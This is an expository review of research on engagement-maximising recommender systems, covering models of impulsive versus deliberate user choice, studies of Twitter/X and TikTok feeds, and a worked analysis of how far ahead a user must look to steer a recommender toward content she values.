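In the models of Cen, Haupt and their colleagues, a user who isn't trying to steer watches only what she likes. Real users also spend time on things they wish they had skipped. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would move it out of reach. A platform that treats time spent as a measure of value can make the same mistake, even if its only aim is to make users happy.

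A user has inconsistent preferences when she spends more time on items she values less. Kleinberg and colleagues explain this by modeling her as two decision-makers. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, while System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. They treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

### How long a session lasts

System 2 decides whether to open the app. Each item then hooks System 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. When an item hooks System 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave, so System 2 can end the session only after an item that fails to hook System 1.

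After each item, System 2 has had enough with probability $\alpha$. (The paper writes this as $1-q$.) Let $L$ be the number of items it wants on average. It always wants the first one, and with probability $1-\alpha$ it is then back where it started, so

$$L = 1 + (1-\alpha)L, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The number of items System 2 wants follows a geometric distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely at every step. If $\alpha = 0.2$, System 2 wants five items on average.

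Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook System 1. By the same reasoning, the average number of extra items $M$ satisfies $M = p(1+M)$, so $M = p/(1-p)$. The expected length of the whole session is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An item is worth $\bar v$ on average while System 2 still wants more, and nothing afterwards. Every item also costs the user $W$, the value of what she could have done with the time. If she opens the app, her expected welfare is

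$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{\alpha} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 anticipates the extra items, so she stays away if this is negative.

### The same rise in engagement with opposite effects

Suppose each item is worth 2 to the user, her time is worth 1 per item, and she wants five items on average. The table shows what happens if the platform makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

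| Chance that an item hooks System 1 | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (14 if she visited) | 0 (−4 if she visited) |

The user's sessions double in length while her welfare falls from 5 to zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, she quits. The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as users going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

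Suppose instead that the platform starts from the first row and makes the feed more interesting, so that she has had enough after one item in ten rather than one in five. Her sessions again grow from 5 items to 10, but her welfare doubles from 5 to 10. A platform that observes only session lengths can't tell these two changes apart.

Making content more moreish can also benefit users, because a gripping video may be worth more to System 2. If an item's value is $2 + 0.8p$, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6 and raises welfare from 5 to 6. But a platform that keeps increasing engagement will push $p$ to about 0.9, where sessions last 13.6 items and welfare is zero.

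### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the most engagement can differ from the best feed for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish (harder to stop consuming), or it may hold her interest for longer but give her less value per item. In the second case, a platform might offer a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered her question.

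This second problem can arise even if System 1 plays no role. If a user wants two videos worth 3 each, her welfare is $2 \times (3-1) = 4$. If the platform offers a series of five worth 1.5 each, she watches for more than twice as long, but her welfare is $5 \times (1.5-1) = 2.5$.

Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose $p$ is never above $a$, the average value of an item is always within $b$ of some value $v_0$, and sessions on the best feed for the user last $T$ items. By maximising engagement, the platform then costs her at most

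$$2bT + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.1$, $v_0 = 2$ and $T = 10$, this is about 2.1, while the best possible welfare is roughly 10. Almost all of the potential loss comes from differences in value, because a small loss on each item adds up over a session.

### Temptation and enrichment

Kleinberg and colleagues focus on how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, focus on what they choose. In their model, each item has an enrichment $u$, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation $v$, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest choice score,

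$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to enrichment. Her options always include something outside the platform.

The following example uses invented scores and $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside the platform: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
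| Outside the platform: revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If her alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture does no good, because she will gamble instead. The science show is tempting enough to keep her, and she gets 5. But if the platform also recommends the cat video, she picks that and gets only 1. An extra recommendation can therefore do a lot of harm here, whereas in ordinary models it can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it.

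If her alternative is revising, the platform should recommend the lecture or recommend nothing, leaving her to revise. The best recommendation therefore depends on what she would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues prove that in each round the platform should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, including the enrichment she gets from her alternative if she turns the item down. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative she has at that moment.

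One of the researchers learned from experience that recommending an enriching film doesn't mean it will be watched. They ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the proposed rule gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It also did best in a simulation based on film ratings from MovieLens. But MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people saw and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices, and they assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment. The simulations show that the rule works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people do. The model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better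 than X, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

In the first model, a user can protect herself only by staying away. In the second, she can't resist a tempting option once it is in front of her, but she could choose a better recommender beforehand. Anwar and colleagues predict that new users offered a choice between an enrichment-based recommender and an engagement-based one would always choose the enrichment-based one, because their deliberate side would be choosing. They have not tested this, and someone who switches feeds mid-session may choose more impulsively. Neither model lets the user change the feed through her own behaviour, a possibility that Shirali adds.

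### Evidence from Twitter and X

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

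The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
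| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But people said they preferred its selection only slightly to a chronological feed, a weaker preference than one would expect from the extra time, and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The gap between engagement and stated preferences is therefore clearest for politics, but the results do not show that people would rather have a chronological feed overall.

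The study has some limitations. It captured each feed at a single moment, and participants had to judge every tweet instead of scrolling past some. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They compared the users' stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts, using a language model to label the posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. But the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values.

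The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. A negative correlation doesn't prove that people dislike the amplified posts, since someone who cares most about nature may still want to read about national security.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are partly responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but those for replies were close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. People often reply to posts they object to. Because X's 2023 weights favoured replies over likes, a user who argued with a post could get more posts like it. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally. They recorded only 961 usable acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement.

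In a randomised experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023. Among roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching had no significant effect on subjective wellbeing, whether people moved to the algorithmic feed or to the chronological one.

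One would expect this if the algorithm increased time on X without adding much value. However, Gauthier and colleagues measured life satisfaction, which a change of feed may be too minor to affect. They did not ask whether people thought their time on X was well spent, which would test Kleinberg and colleagues' model more closely.

### Optimising for return visits

A platform could measure whether users come back instead of how long they stay. In the earlier example, when nothing hooks System 1, users visit if their time is worth 2 or less per item. At $p = 0.75$, they visit only if it is worth 1.25 or less. Users with the best alternatives leave first, so longer sessions with fewer visitors are a warning sign. But each user keeps visiting until her welfare reaches zero, so the platform may not notice the problem until she has left.

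Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow the frequency of visits to change gradually. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1(t-t')} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2(t-t')} \right).$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate, and the sum runs over past visits at times $t'$. Each visit directly triggers an average of $a_1$ further visits through System 1 and $a_2$ through System 2. Both values depend on what the user saw. These effects fade at rates $b_1$ and $b_2$. The key assumption is that $b_1 > b_2$, so the pull of moreish content fades faster than the pull of useful content.

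Suppose an evening of clickbait triggers an average of 0.4 further visits through System 1, with the effect fading at a rate of 2 per day, and an evening of useful videos triggers 0.2 through System 2, fading at 0.1 per day. Within a day, the clickbait has triggered 0.35 visits and the useful videos only 0.02. After two days, the useful videos trigger visits at a higher rate than the clickbait, but the clickbait still triggers twice as many in total.

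A platform that counted only return visits would therefore choose the clickbait. Agarwal and colleagues use the timing of visits to separate the two effects, then rank items only by the System 2 effect. They prove that this separation is possible under mild conditions, given enough data.

The method was tested only on synthetic data, and it depends on impulsive visits fading quickly. It does not account for long-term addiction, in which someone may keep coming back regardless of what the last visit was like. Such a habit could look like lasting value, so the method might fail for the users who most need it.

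### Discouraging long sessions

A platform can also keep maximising engagement but suggest breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with little value that is unlikely to hook System 1 or satisfy System 2's interest. Suppose breaks with no value replace a tenth of the items in the earlier example. If $p$ is 0.8, the average session shortens from 9 items to 8.1, counting breaks, and welfare rises from 1 to about 1.9. If $p$ is 0, welfare falls from 5 to 4.4. A platform therefore needs to know how moreish its content is before it can tell whether breaks will help.

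Breaks may also benefit the platform. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines during extended use, and proposes timing breaks to sustain long-term engagement.

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) use a separate module to discourage long sessions. This module gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when she stays too long. The other module gains a point when she accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The researchers simulated users who combine habit with planning, with 200 runs of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

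In simulations by Livella and colleagues, most users who found most of the content addictive fell into addictive behaviour when the recommender only maximised engagement. Adding a second module led to more balanced use, but over time many users left the platform. The results were more stable when both modules learned from every interaction, and also when the engagement module learned more slowly. Some addictive behaviour remained under difficult conditions. The simulations contain no real content or social contact, so they can't show how many people would leave a real platform.

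Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, take restraint further by proposing a recommender that can withhold suggestions. It suggests an outing only if the user's enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the burden of getting there. They too tested their proposal in a simulation. A video platform using this approach would have to estimate the value of whatever else the user might do, which it cannot observe.

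### Asking users what they want

Surveys can help a platform estimate $p$, which measures how moreish its content is. If users say they wanted to watch five items but watched eight, the three extra items give $p/(1-p) = 3$, so $p$ is 0.75. Surveys produce too little data to guide every recommendation, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to decide how far to trust engagement. They advise against simply minimising unwanted time, because it would also be zero if nobody used the platform.

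Some platforms already use surveys in ranking. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop with 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer questions about individual posts. They also agreed that using these predictions in ranking can improve retention. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly because survey answers are scarce and advertising revenue depends on time spent.

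Stated preferences can mislead too. Economists often trust choices more than statements, because people may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear and then act differently. Survey respondents also get tired. In Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation influences ratings, though less than it influences choices. If the user in their example gave enrichment a weight of 0.75 when rating, she would rate the lecture highest and the cat video lowest, the reverse of what she would choose. If a platform followed her ratings, it would recommend the lecture, and she would gamble instead.

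People may also sincerely want things that make a feed more one-sided. Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that the participant had rated. These contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's selection. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

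The small pool of tweets may have contributed to this. The algorithm had chosen about half of them, and there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. This required the researchers to add their own judgment about hostility to what participants said they wanted.

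## How far ahead a user must look to steer an engagement maximiser

Some platforms look beyond engagement by ranking on surveys or return visits, but many users face a recommender that maximises only engagement, and they can change it only through their own behaviour. In a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Shirali studies how a user can steer such a recommender when the items that hold her longest are not the ones she values most. Shirali finds that a user who looks ahead past a certain threshold gains by refusing tempting items until the recommender stops offering them, while a more short-sighted user accepts them and so behaves in the way that maximises engagement.

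### Two items and two kinds of user

In the model, the recommender offers the user an item at each step of a session, and she accepts or refuses it. Her System 2 makes this choice, but if she accepts, her System 1 determines how long she stays. There are only two items, $a$ and $b$. Everyone stays longer with $a$, but users differ in which item they value more.

| | Stay longer with | Value more |
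|---|---|---|
| Type 1 users | $a$ | $b$ |
| Type 2 users | $a$ | $a$ |

Type 1 users may need to steer the recommender because their preferences are inconsistent, but Type 2 users have no need to, since they want the item that best meets its objective.

Shirali's listener who wants calm music at work is a type 1 user, where $a$ is her favourite singer and $b$ is calm music. She picks a song, and the app plays more songs like it until she stops it and picks something else. The length of her engagement is the number of songs that play, and the platform earns more advertising revenue when more songs play.

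The paper's other example is a chatbot that charges for each request and has several modes. A student may learn more from a long conversation, so her interests match the platform's. An engineer who wants a quick answer is a type 1 user. A therapy chatbot might have an affirming mode that keeps clients talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. The client decides whether to engage with a mode, while the algorithm chooses the default mode over weeks of therapy.

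A user who accepts item $a$ spends an average time $\ell(a)$ on it ($1/\alpha$ in the paper's notation), and the item is worth $r(a)$ to her; $\ell(b)$ and $r(b)$ are defined the same way for item $b$. Each user type first commits to a probability $f$ of accepting each item, and the recommender then best responds. The recommender is given every type's strategy but not the type of the user it is facing. It starts from each type's share of the population and updates with Bayes' rule after every response. The types' strategies must be in equilibrium with one another.

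The horror fan in Cen and colleagues' model can get a better feed just by correcting the platform's picture of her. A type 1 user also has to refuse $a$ often enough to make it unprofitable, as in the earlier game with tempting and valued videos. If $a$ holds her for 10 minutes and $b$ for 5, she has to accept $a$ less than half the time. In general, the fraction of the time she accepts $a$ has to be below $\ell(b)/\ell(a)$.

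### Why the recommender opens with the tempting item

Shirali's Theorem 4.1 gives the recommender's best response. For each user type $\theta$, it calculates a weight

$$h_\theta = \frac{1-\gamma_R}{\left(1-\gamma_R f_\theta(a)\right)\left(1-\gamma_R f_\theta(b)\right)}\Big[f_\theta(a)\,\ell_\theta(a) - f_\theta(b)\,\ell_\theta(b)\Big],$$

where $\gamma_R$ is the recommender's own discount factor. If $\lambda_\theta$ is the probability it currently gives to type $\theta$, it offers $a$ whenever

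$$\sum_\theta \lambda_\theta h_\theta \ge 0,$$

and $b$ otherwise. The rule is linear in its beliefs, so each type adds to the sum in proportion to its probability.

The weight measures how much more engagement the recommender can expect from that type if it opens with $a$ rather than $b$, assuming it switches items after a refusal. If $a$ lasts 10 minutes, $b$ lasts 5 and $\gamma_R = 0.5$, a type 1 user who always refuses $a$ has weight $-5$, because opening with $a$ wastes a step in which she would have spent 5 minutes on $b$. A type 2 user who accepts everything has weight $(10-5)/(1-0.5) = 10$. If the recommender opened with $b$, she would accept it and reveal nothing about her type, so the recommender would keep serving $b$ and lose 5 minutes at every step.

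If half the users are of each type, the sum is $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 10 = 2.5$, so the recommender opens with $a$. Only type 1 users refuse it, so the user's response reveals her type. After one refusal, the recommender gives type 2 a probability of zero, the sum drops to $-5$, and it serves $b$ for the rest of the session. A type 1 user therefore has to refuse only once, but she gets nothing from that step.

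### How other users affect the first recommendation

A type 1 user could avoid even this cost if the recommender opened with $b$. Whether it does depends on the other users. Shirali defines the margin facing a type as the sum of the weighted contributions of all other types:

$$m_\theta = \sum_{\theta' \ne \theta} \lambda_{\theta'} h_{\theta'}.$$

A large positive margin means that other users give the recommender a strong reason to open with $a$. With the lengths and discount factor above, type 2 users have a weight of 10 whether or not they accept $b$. If type 1 users make up a share $\lambda$ of the population and all refuse $a$, they contribute $-5\lambda$ against a margin of $10(1-\lambda)$. They get $b$ from the first step only if

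$$5\lambda \ge 10(1-\lambda), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A simple majority is not enough, because the recommender loses only 5 minutes when it wrongly opens with $a$ but the equivalent of 10 when it wrongly opens with $b$.

If type 1 users have more than two thirds of the population, they don't have to refuse $a$ every time. Theorem 5.1 defines their steerable set, which contains every acceptance rate for $a$ that gets them $b$ from the first step:

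$$F_\theta = \left\{ f < \frac{\ell(b)}{\ell(a)} \;:\; \lambda_\theta\big(\ell(b) - f\,\ell(a)\big) \ge (1-\gamma_R f)\, m_\theta \right\}.$$

The left side is what their refusals contribute towards $b$, and the right side is what they have to outweigh.

| Type 1 users' share | Margin | How often they can accept $a$ and still get $b$ first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | no rate works |
| 67% | 3.3 | never |
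| 80% | 2 | up to 29% of the time |
| 90% | 1 | up to 41% of the time |
| 100% | 0 | anything under 50% |

When the steerable set is not empty, even a completely short-sighted user gets the item she prefers. The recommender predicts the refusals and serves $b$, so she never has to carry them out. Patience matters only when the set is empty, which happens when she has too few allies. Type 1 users are in this way like the chess fans in Haupt and colleagues' model, who had to give something up to be recognised because the majority liked something else.

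A type 1 user's allies need not share all her interests, as long as they refuse $a$. Suppose 30% of users are type 2, and two other types, each 35% of users, both prefer $b$. If one of these two types refuses $a$, the other faces a margin of $0.3 \times 10 - 0.35 \times 5 = 1.25$. Its own refusals contribute $0.35 \times 5 = 1.75$, so by refusing too it gets $b$ from the start. If the first accepts $a$ instead, the margin rises to 6.5 and the second can't overcome it. When both are too short-sighted to accept an immediate loss for a later gain, each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, and whether they get $a$ or $b$ all evening can depend on what they expect of each other.

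Shirali observes that when the margin is positive, a more far-sighted recommender enlarges the steerable set, so that even slight disengagement can influence the recommender. This is true for a fixed margin, but the recommender's foresight also changes the margin. At $\gamma_R = 0.9$, type 2 users who accept everything have a weight of 50 instead of 10, so type 1 users must make up ten elevenths of the population, or about 91%, to get $b$ from the first step. In this example, patience makes free steering harder, because the recommender will waste a step on each of many type 1 users to find the few users it can keep on $a$ for a long time.

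### The critical horizon

Now suppose the steerable set is empty, so the recommender opens with $a$. A type 1 user with discount factor $\gamma$ can accept it at every step, which is worth

$$r(a) + \gamma r(a) + \gamma^2 r(a) + \dots = \frac{r(a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Or she can refuse once, get nothing for that step, and receive $b$ from then on:

$$0 + \gamma r(b) + \gamma^2 r(b) + \dots = \frac{\gamma\, r(b)}{1-\gamma}.$$

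Refusing is better if $\gamma r(b) > r(a)$. In terms of her effective horizon, she steers if

$$\gamma > \frac{r(a)}{r(b)}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the critical horizon, which Shirali uses to measure the burden of alignment.

The formula is also easy to interpret without discounting. The user gives up $r(a)$ when she refuses $a$, and each $b$ she gets afterwards is worth $r(b)-r(a)$ more than the $a$ it replaces. She therefore needs $r(a)/(r(b)-r(a))$ further steps to make up the loss. The critical horizon is this number plus one, to include the step at which she refused.

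The table uses $r(b) = 10$.

| Value of the tempting item, $r(a)$ | Loss per step from accepting it | Discount factor she needs | Critical horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | above 0.3 | 1.4 steps |
| 6 | 4 | above 0.6 | 2.5 steps |
| 8 | 2 | above 0.8 | 5 steps |
| 9 | 1 | above 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | above 0.99 | 100 steps |

She can't reduce the burden by refusing only some of the time. If she accepts $a$ with probability $f$, and this is low enough for a refusal to move the recommender to $b$, her total value is

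$$\frac{r(b)}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r(b) - f\,r(a)}{1-\gamma f}.$$

This rises steadily with $f$ if $\gamma$ is below $r(a)/r(b)$ and falls steadily if $\gamma$ is above it. With $r(a) = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, always refusing is worth 90, accepting 40% of the time is worth 88, and always accepting is worth 60. At $\gamma = 0.5$, they are worth 10, 10.5 and 12. Whenever she accepts $a$, she faces the same choice at the next step, so if refusing was worthwhile, accepting only delays it.

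The critical horizon does not depend on the lengths or the margin. They determine whether the steerable set is empty, but when it is empty, a type 1 user in a group of 1% needs to look no further ahead than one in a group of 40%. Shirali finds the same threshold when chance determines the first item, as when someone lands on a video platform without having chosen what to watch, provided the margin is too large for the user's type to overcome. A signal that takes extra effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can lower the threshold.

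### What a short-sighted user loses

A type 1 user whose horizon is too short accepts $a$ every time, so the recommender never has a reason to offer her $b$. Shirali describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, referring only to their behaviour. Their preferences stay fixed throughout the model, so the listener at work still wants calm music while the app plays her favourite singer. But a type 2 user who accepts everything produces the same record of acceptances, so the platform cannot tell from that record that the type 1 user would have preferred something else.

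To measure what she loses, Shirali adds up her rewards over $T$ steps without discounting and compares the total with what an almost perfectly patient user would get. The patient user refuses once and then receives $b$, so the short-sighted user's regret is

$$(T-1)\,r(b) - T\,r(a) = T\big(r(b)-r(a)\big) - r(b).$$

With $r(b) = 10$, regret after 100 steps is 390 if $r(a) = 6$ and 90 if $r(a) = 9$. It keeps growing for as long as she goes on accepting $a$. Corollary 5.4 states that regret stays constant if and only if the user's horizon exceeds the critical one. This needs a qualification, because a short-sighted user with a non-empty steerable set gets $b$ from the start and has nothing to regret. The proof in fact relies on populations in which type 1 users are few. (It also has the recommender serving $b$ to a user who always engages with $a$, where it must mean $a$.)

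The critical horizon is a poor measure of harm, because it is longest when the user loses least by choosing each tempting item. A user fails to steer only when $r(a)/r(b)$ is at least $\gamma$, so her loss per step is at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of $r(b)$. If her effective horizon is 10 steps, she loses at most a tenth of $r(b)$ per step by giving in. With a horizon of two steps, she can lose up to half. When the critical horizon is 100 steps, a user who falls short of it gets a feed worth 9.9 per step instead of 10.

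At the other extreme, if $a$ is worth nothing or less to her, she refuses it however short-sighted she is. The model therefore explains why someone would settle for items that are good but not the best available, but not why people start watching things they already know they will regret.

How bad the loss is also depends on why the user discounts the future. Haghtalab and colleagues mention two reasons, uncertainty about whether a person will take part in later rounds and a bias towards the present. Suppose a commuter has a 10% chance of closing her music app after each step, perhaps because her bus has arrived. Her discount factor is 0.9 even if she is perfectly patient, and her effective horizon of 10 is the number of steps she can expect. If she doesn't steer because she will probably leave soon, her choice is sensible, and the regret formula counts losses from later steps that she will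 probably not be there to enjoy. But she has a real loss if she stays all evening and gives in each time because she puts too much weight on the next few minutes.

### When one refusal is not enough

In the model, a single refusal changes the feed for good. Real recommenders may need more evidence. Shirali does not analyse this case, but the same comparison extends to it. If the recommender switches only after $k$ refusals, and the user gets nothing from those steps, steering is worth $\gamma^k r(b)/(1-\gamma)$. It pays if

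$$\gamma > \left(\frac{r(a)}{r(b)}\right)^{1/k}.$$

| Refusals needed | Critical horizon if $r(a) = 6$ | Critical horizon if $r(a) = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 steps | 10 steps |
| 5 | 10 steps | 48 steps |
| 20 | 40 steps | 190 steps |
| 100 | 196 steps | 950 steps |

The horizon a user needs grows almost in proportion to the number of refusals required, and the bound on her loss per step becomes much weaker. If one refusal is enough, a user with a horizon of 39 steps gives in only when $a$ is worth nearly as much as $b$. If she needs 20 refusals, she gives in even when $a$ is worth 40% less than $b$.

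A recommender that needs many refusals is harder to steer than one that reacts late to a single refusal. Suppose the feed changes 20 steps after one refusal, and the user can accept $a$ while she waits. With $r(a) = 6$, her critical horizon is about 11 steps instead of 40, because she gives up only one item. The delays that Haghtalab and colleagues propose push the benefit of a refusal into the future. Requiring repeated refusals also makes the user give up more items.

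Experiments suggest that one signal is far from enough on TikTok. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran automated accounts that rewatched and liked every video on their assigned interest and followed its creator. The share of matching videos began to rise markedly after the accounts had seen an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food, only some of which matched. If one in five did, the accounts would have sent signals on about 13 gaming videos or 28 food videos before the feed responded. The accounts expressed interest rather than refusing videos, so their results give only a rough idea of $k$.

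To test refusals directly, Kaplan and colleagues trained a TikTok account to receive cooking videos, made copies of it with the same history, and had the copies behave differently over the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos and 16% for those that skipped everything. The skipping accounts were therefore shown about 32 cooking videos each on average, whereas a user in the model who refuses cooking would have been shown one. However, because these accounts skipped every video, TikTok received no sign of what they would have preferred. A user who skipped cooking but watched what she liked might have got rid of the cooking videos sooner.

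This result raises a harder problem than a large $k$. If refusals reduce the supply of $a$ without ending it, and the supply recovers when they stop, the user has to go on refusing indefinitely. Suppose $a$ makes up a share $p$ of her feed if she accepts it and a smaller share $q$ if she keeps refusing it, and the rest is $b$. Each step is worth $p\,r(a) + (1-p)\,r(b)$ on average if she accepts everything and $(1-q)\,r(b)$ if she refuses $a$. Refusing is better only if

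$$\frac{p-q}{p} > \frac{r(a)}{r(b)}.$$

So her refusals have to cut the supply by a fraction larger than $a$'s value divided by $b$'s. This condition doesn't depend on the discount factor, so looking further ahead doesn't help. Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by 47.5%. If that were the lasting effect, steering would be worthwhile for someone who valued a cooking video at 4 and other videos at 10, but not for someone who valued a cooking video at 6, even if she were perfectly patient.

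That calculation is pessimistic, because the 16% is an average over a period in which the share was still falling. But in 11 of 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, Kaplan and colleagues found that accounts that skipped a topic for 200 videos and then resumed watching it received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. These users would not be able to reject a topic once and then watch whatever they liked without being shown more of it.

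### Steps and minutes

In the model, a refusal uses up a step just as an accepted item does. On a real feed, a refusal may take three seconds and an accepted item ten minutes. If a user has a fixed amount of time in the evening, refusing an item uses very little of it.

Suppose she has an hour. Items of type $a$ take 10 minutes and are worth 6 each, while items of type $b$ take 5 minutes and are worth 10 each. Accepting $a$ throughout gives her 36. If she refuses 20 times at three seconds each, she uses a minute and has time for almost 12 items of type $b$, worth about 118. She should steer, although the critical horizon in the table above was 40 steps for the same values and number of refusals.

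Shirali allows for such effects by including anything that depends on an item's length in the average reward. If the user could spend each minute on something else worth 0.5, $a$ would be worth $6 - 5 = 1$ to her and $b$ would be worth $10 - 2.5 = 7.5$. With one refusal needed, the critical horizon would fall from 2.5 steps to about 1.2. Estimates of the burden on a real platform must therefore subtract the value of the user's time first, and this correction matters most for the items that hold people longest.

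The size of a step also differs between the two examples. For the music listener, a step is a run of songs lasting perhaps half an hour, while for the therapy client it may be a whole conversation. If the client uses the chatbot once a week, a critical horizon of 10 steps means looking more than two months ahead. That may be much harder for her than looking ten videos ahead would be for a TikTok user.

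### How far the assumptions carry

With only two items, the recommender has to offer $b$ once it gives up on $a$. A real platform has many tempting items. If the listener refuses her favourite singer, the app may try another singer she can't ignore, then a third. A user who has to reject 20 such items before she gets calm music needs the same horizon as one who has to reject a single item 20 times. Feeds also mix content instead of switching completely from one kind to another. Even after accounts had engaged with every gaming video they saw, about a third of the videos that Baumann and colleagues recorded for them were about something else.

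The model also fixes a user's interests within a session, and each new session starts from the population shares rather than from her history. This suits the music listener, because an app that kept her refusals from work might withhold the singer in the evening, when she wants to hear them. But keeping a history would help someone whose interests are stable, because one refusal could improve many later sessions, giving her more steps in which to make up for what she lost by refusing. Real platforms do keep histories, so the model's critical horizon may be too high for people with steady tastes. For people with changing tastes, the model leaves out the harm that past refusals can do in later sessions.

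The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender knows how every type behaves. Shirali acknowledges that both are simplifications, and defends the second by arguing that platforms have abundant data on behaviour. But those data only cover strategies that people actually use. Each user type acts as a single player in the model, so when its members are short-sighted, all of them accept $a$. If one unusually patient member refused it, she would be doing something that no known type does. Bayes' rule is undefined for an event that has zero probability under every type, so the recommender might treat her refusal as noise. The threshold therefore applies to whole types, and a patient individual in an impatient type has no guarantee of success.

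The model's recommender also learns only from whether she engages, not from how long. A real one would record that she spent 10 minutes on $a$, and System 2 has no control over how long she stays.

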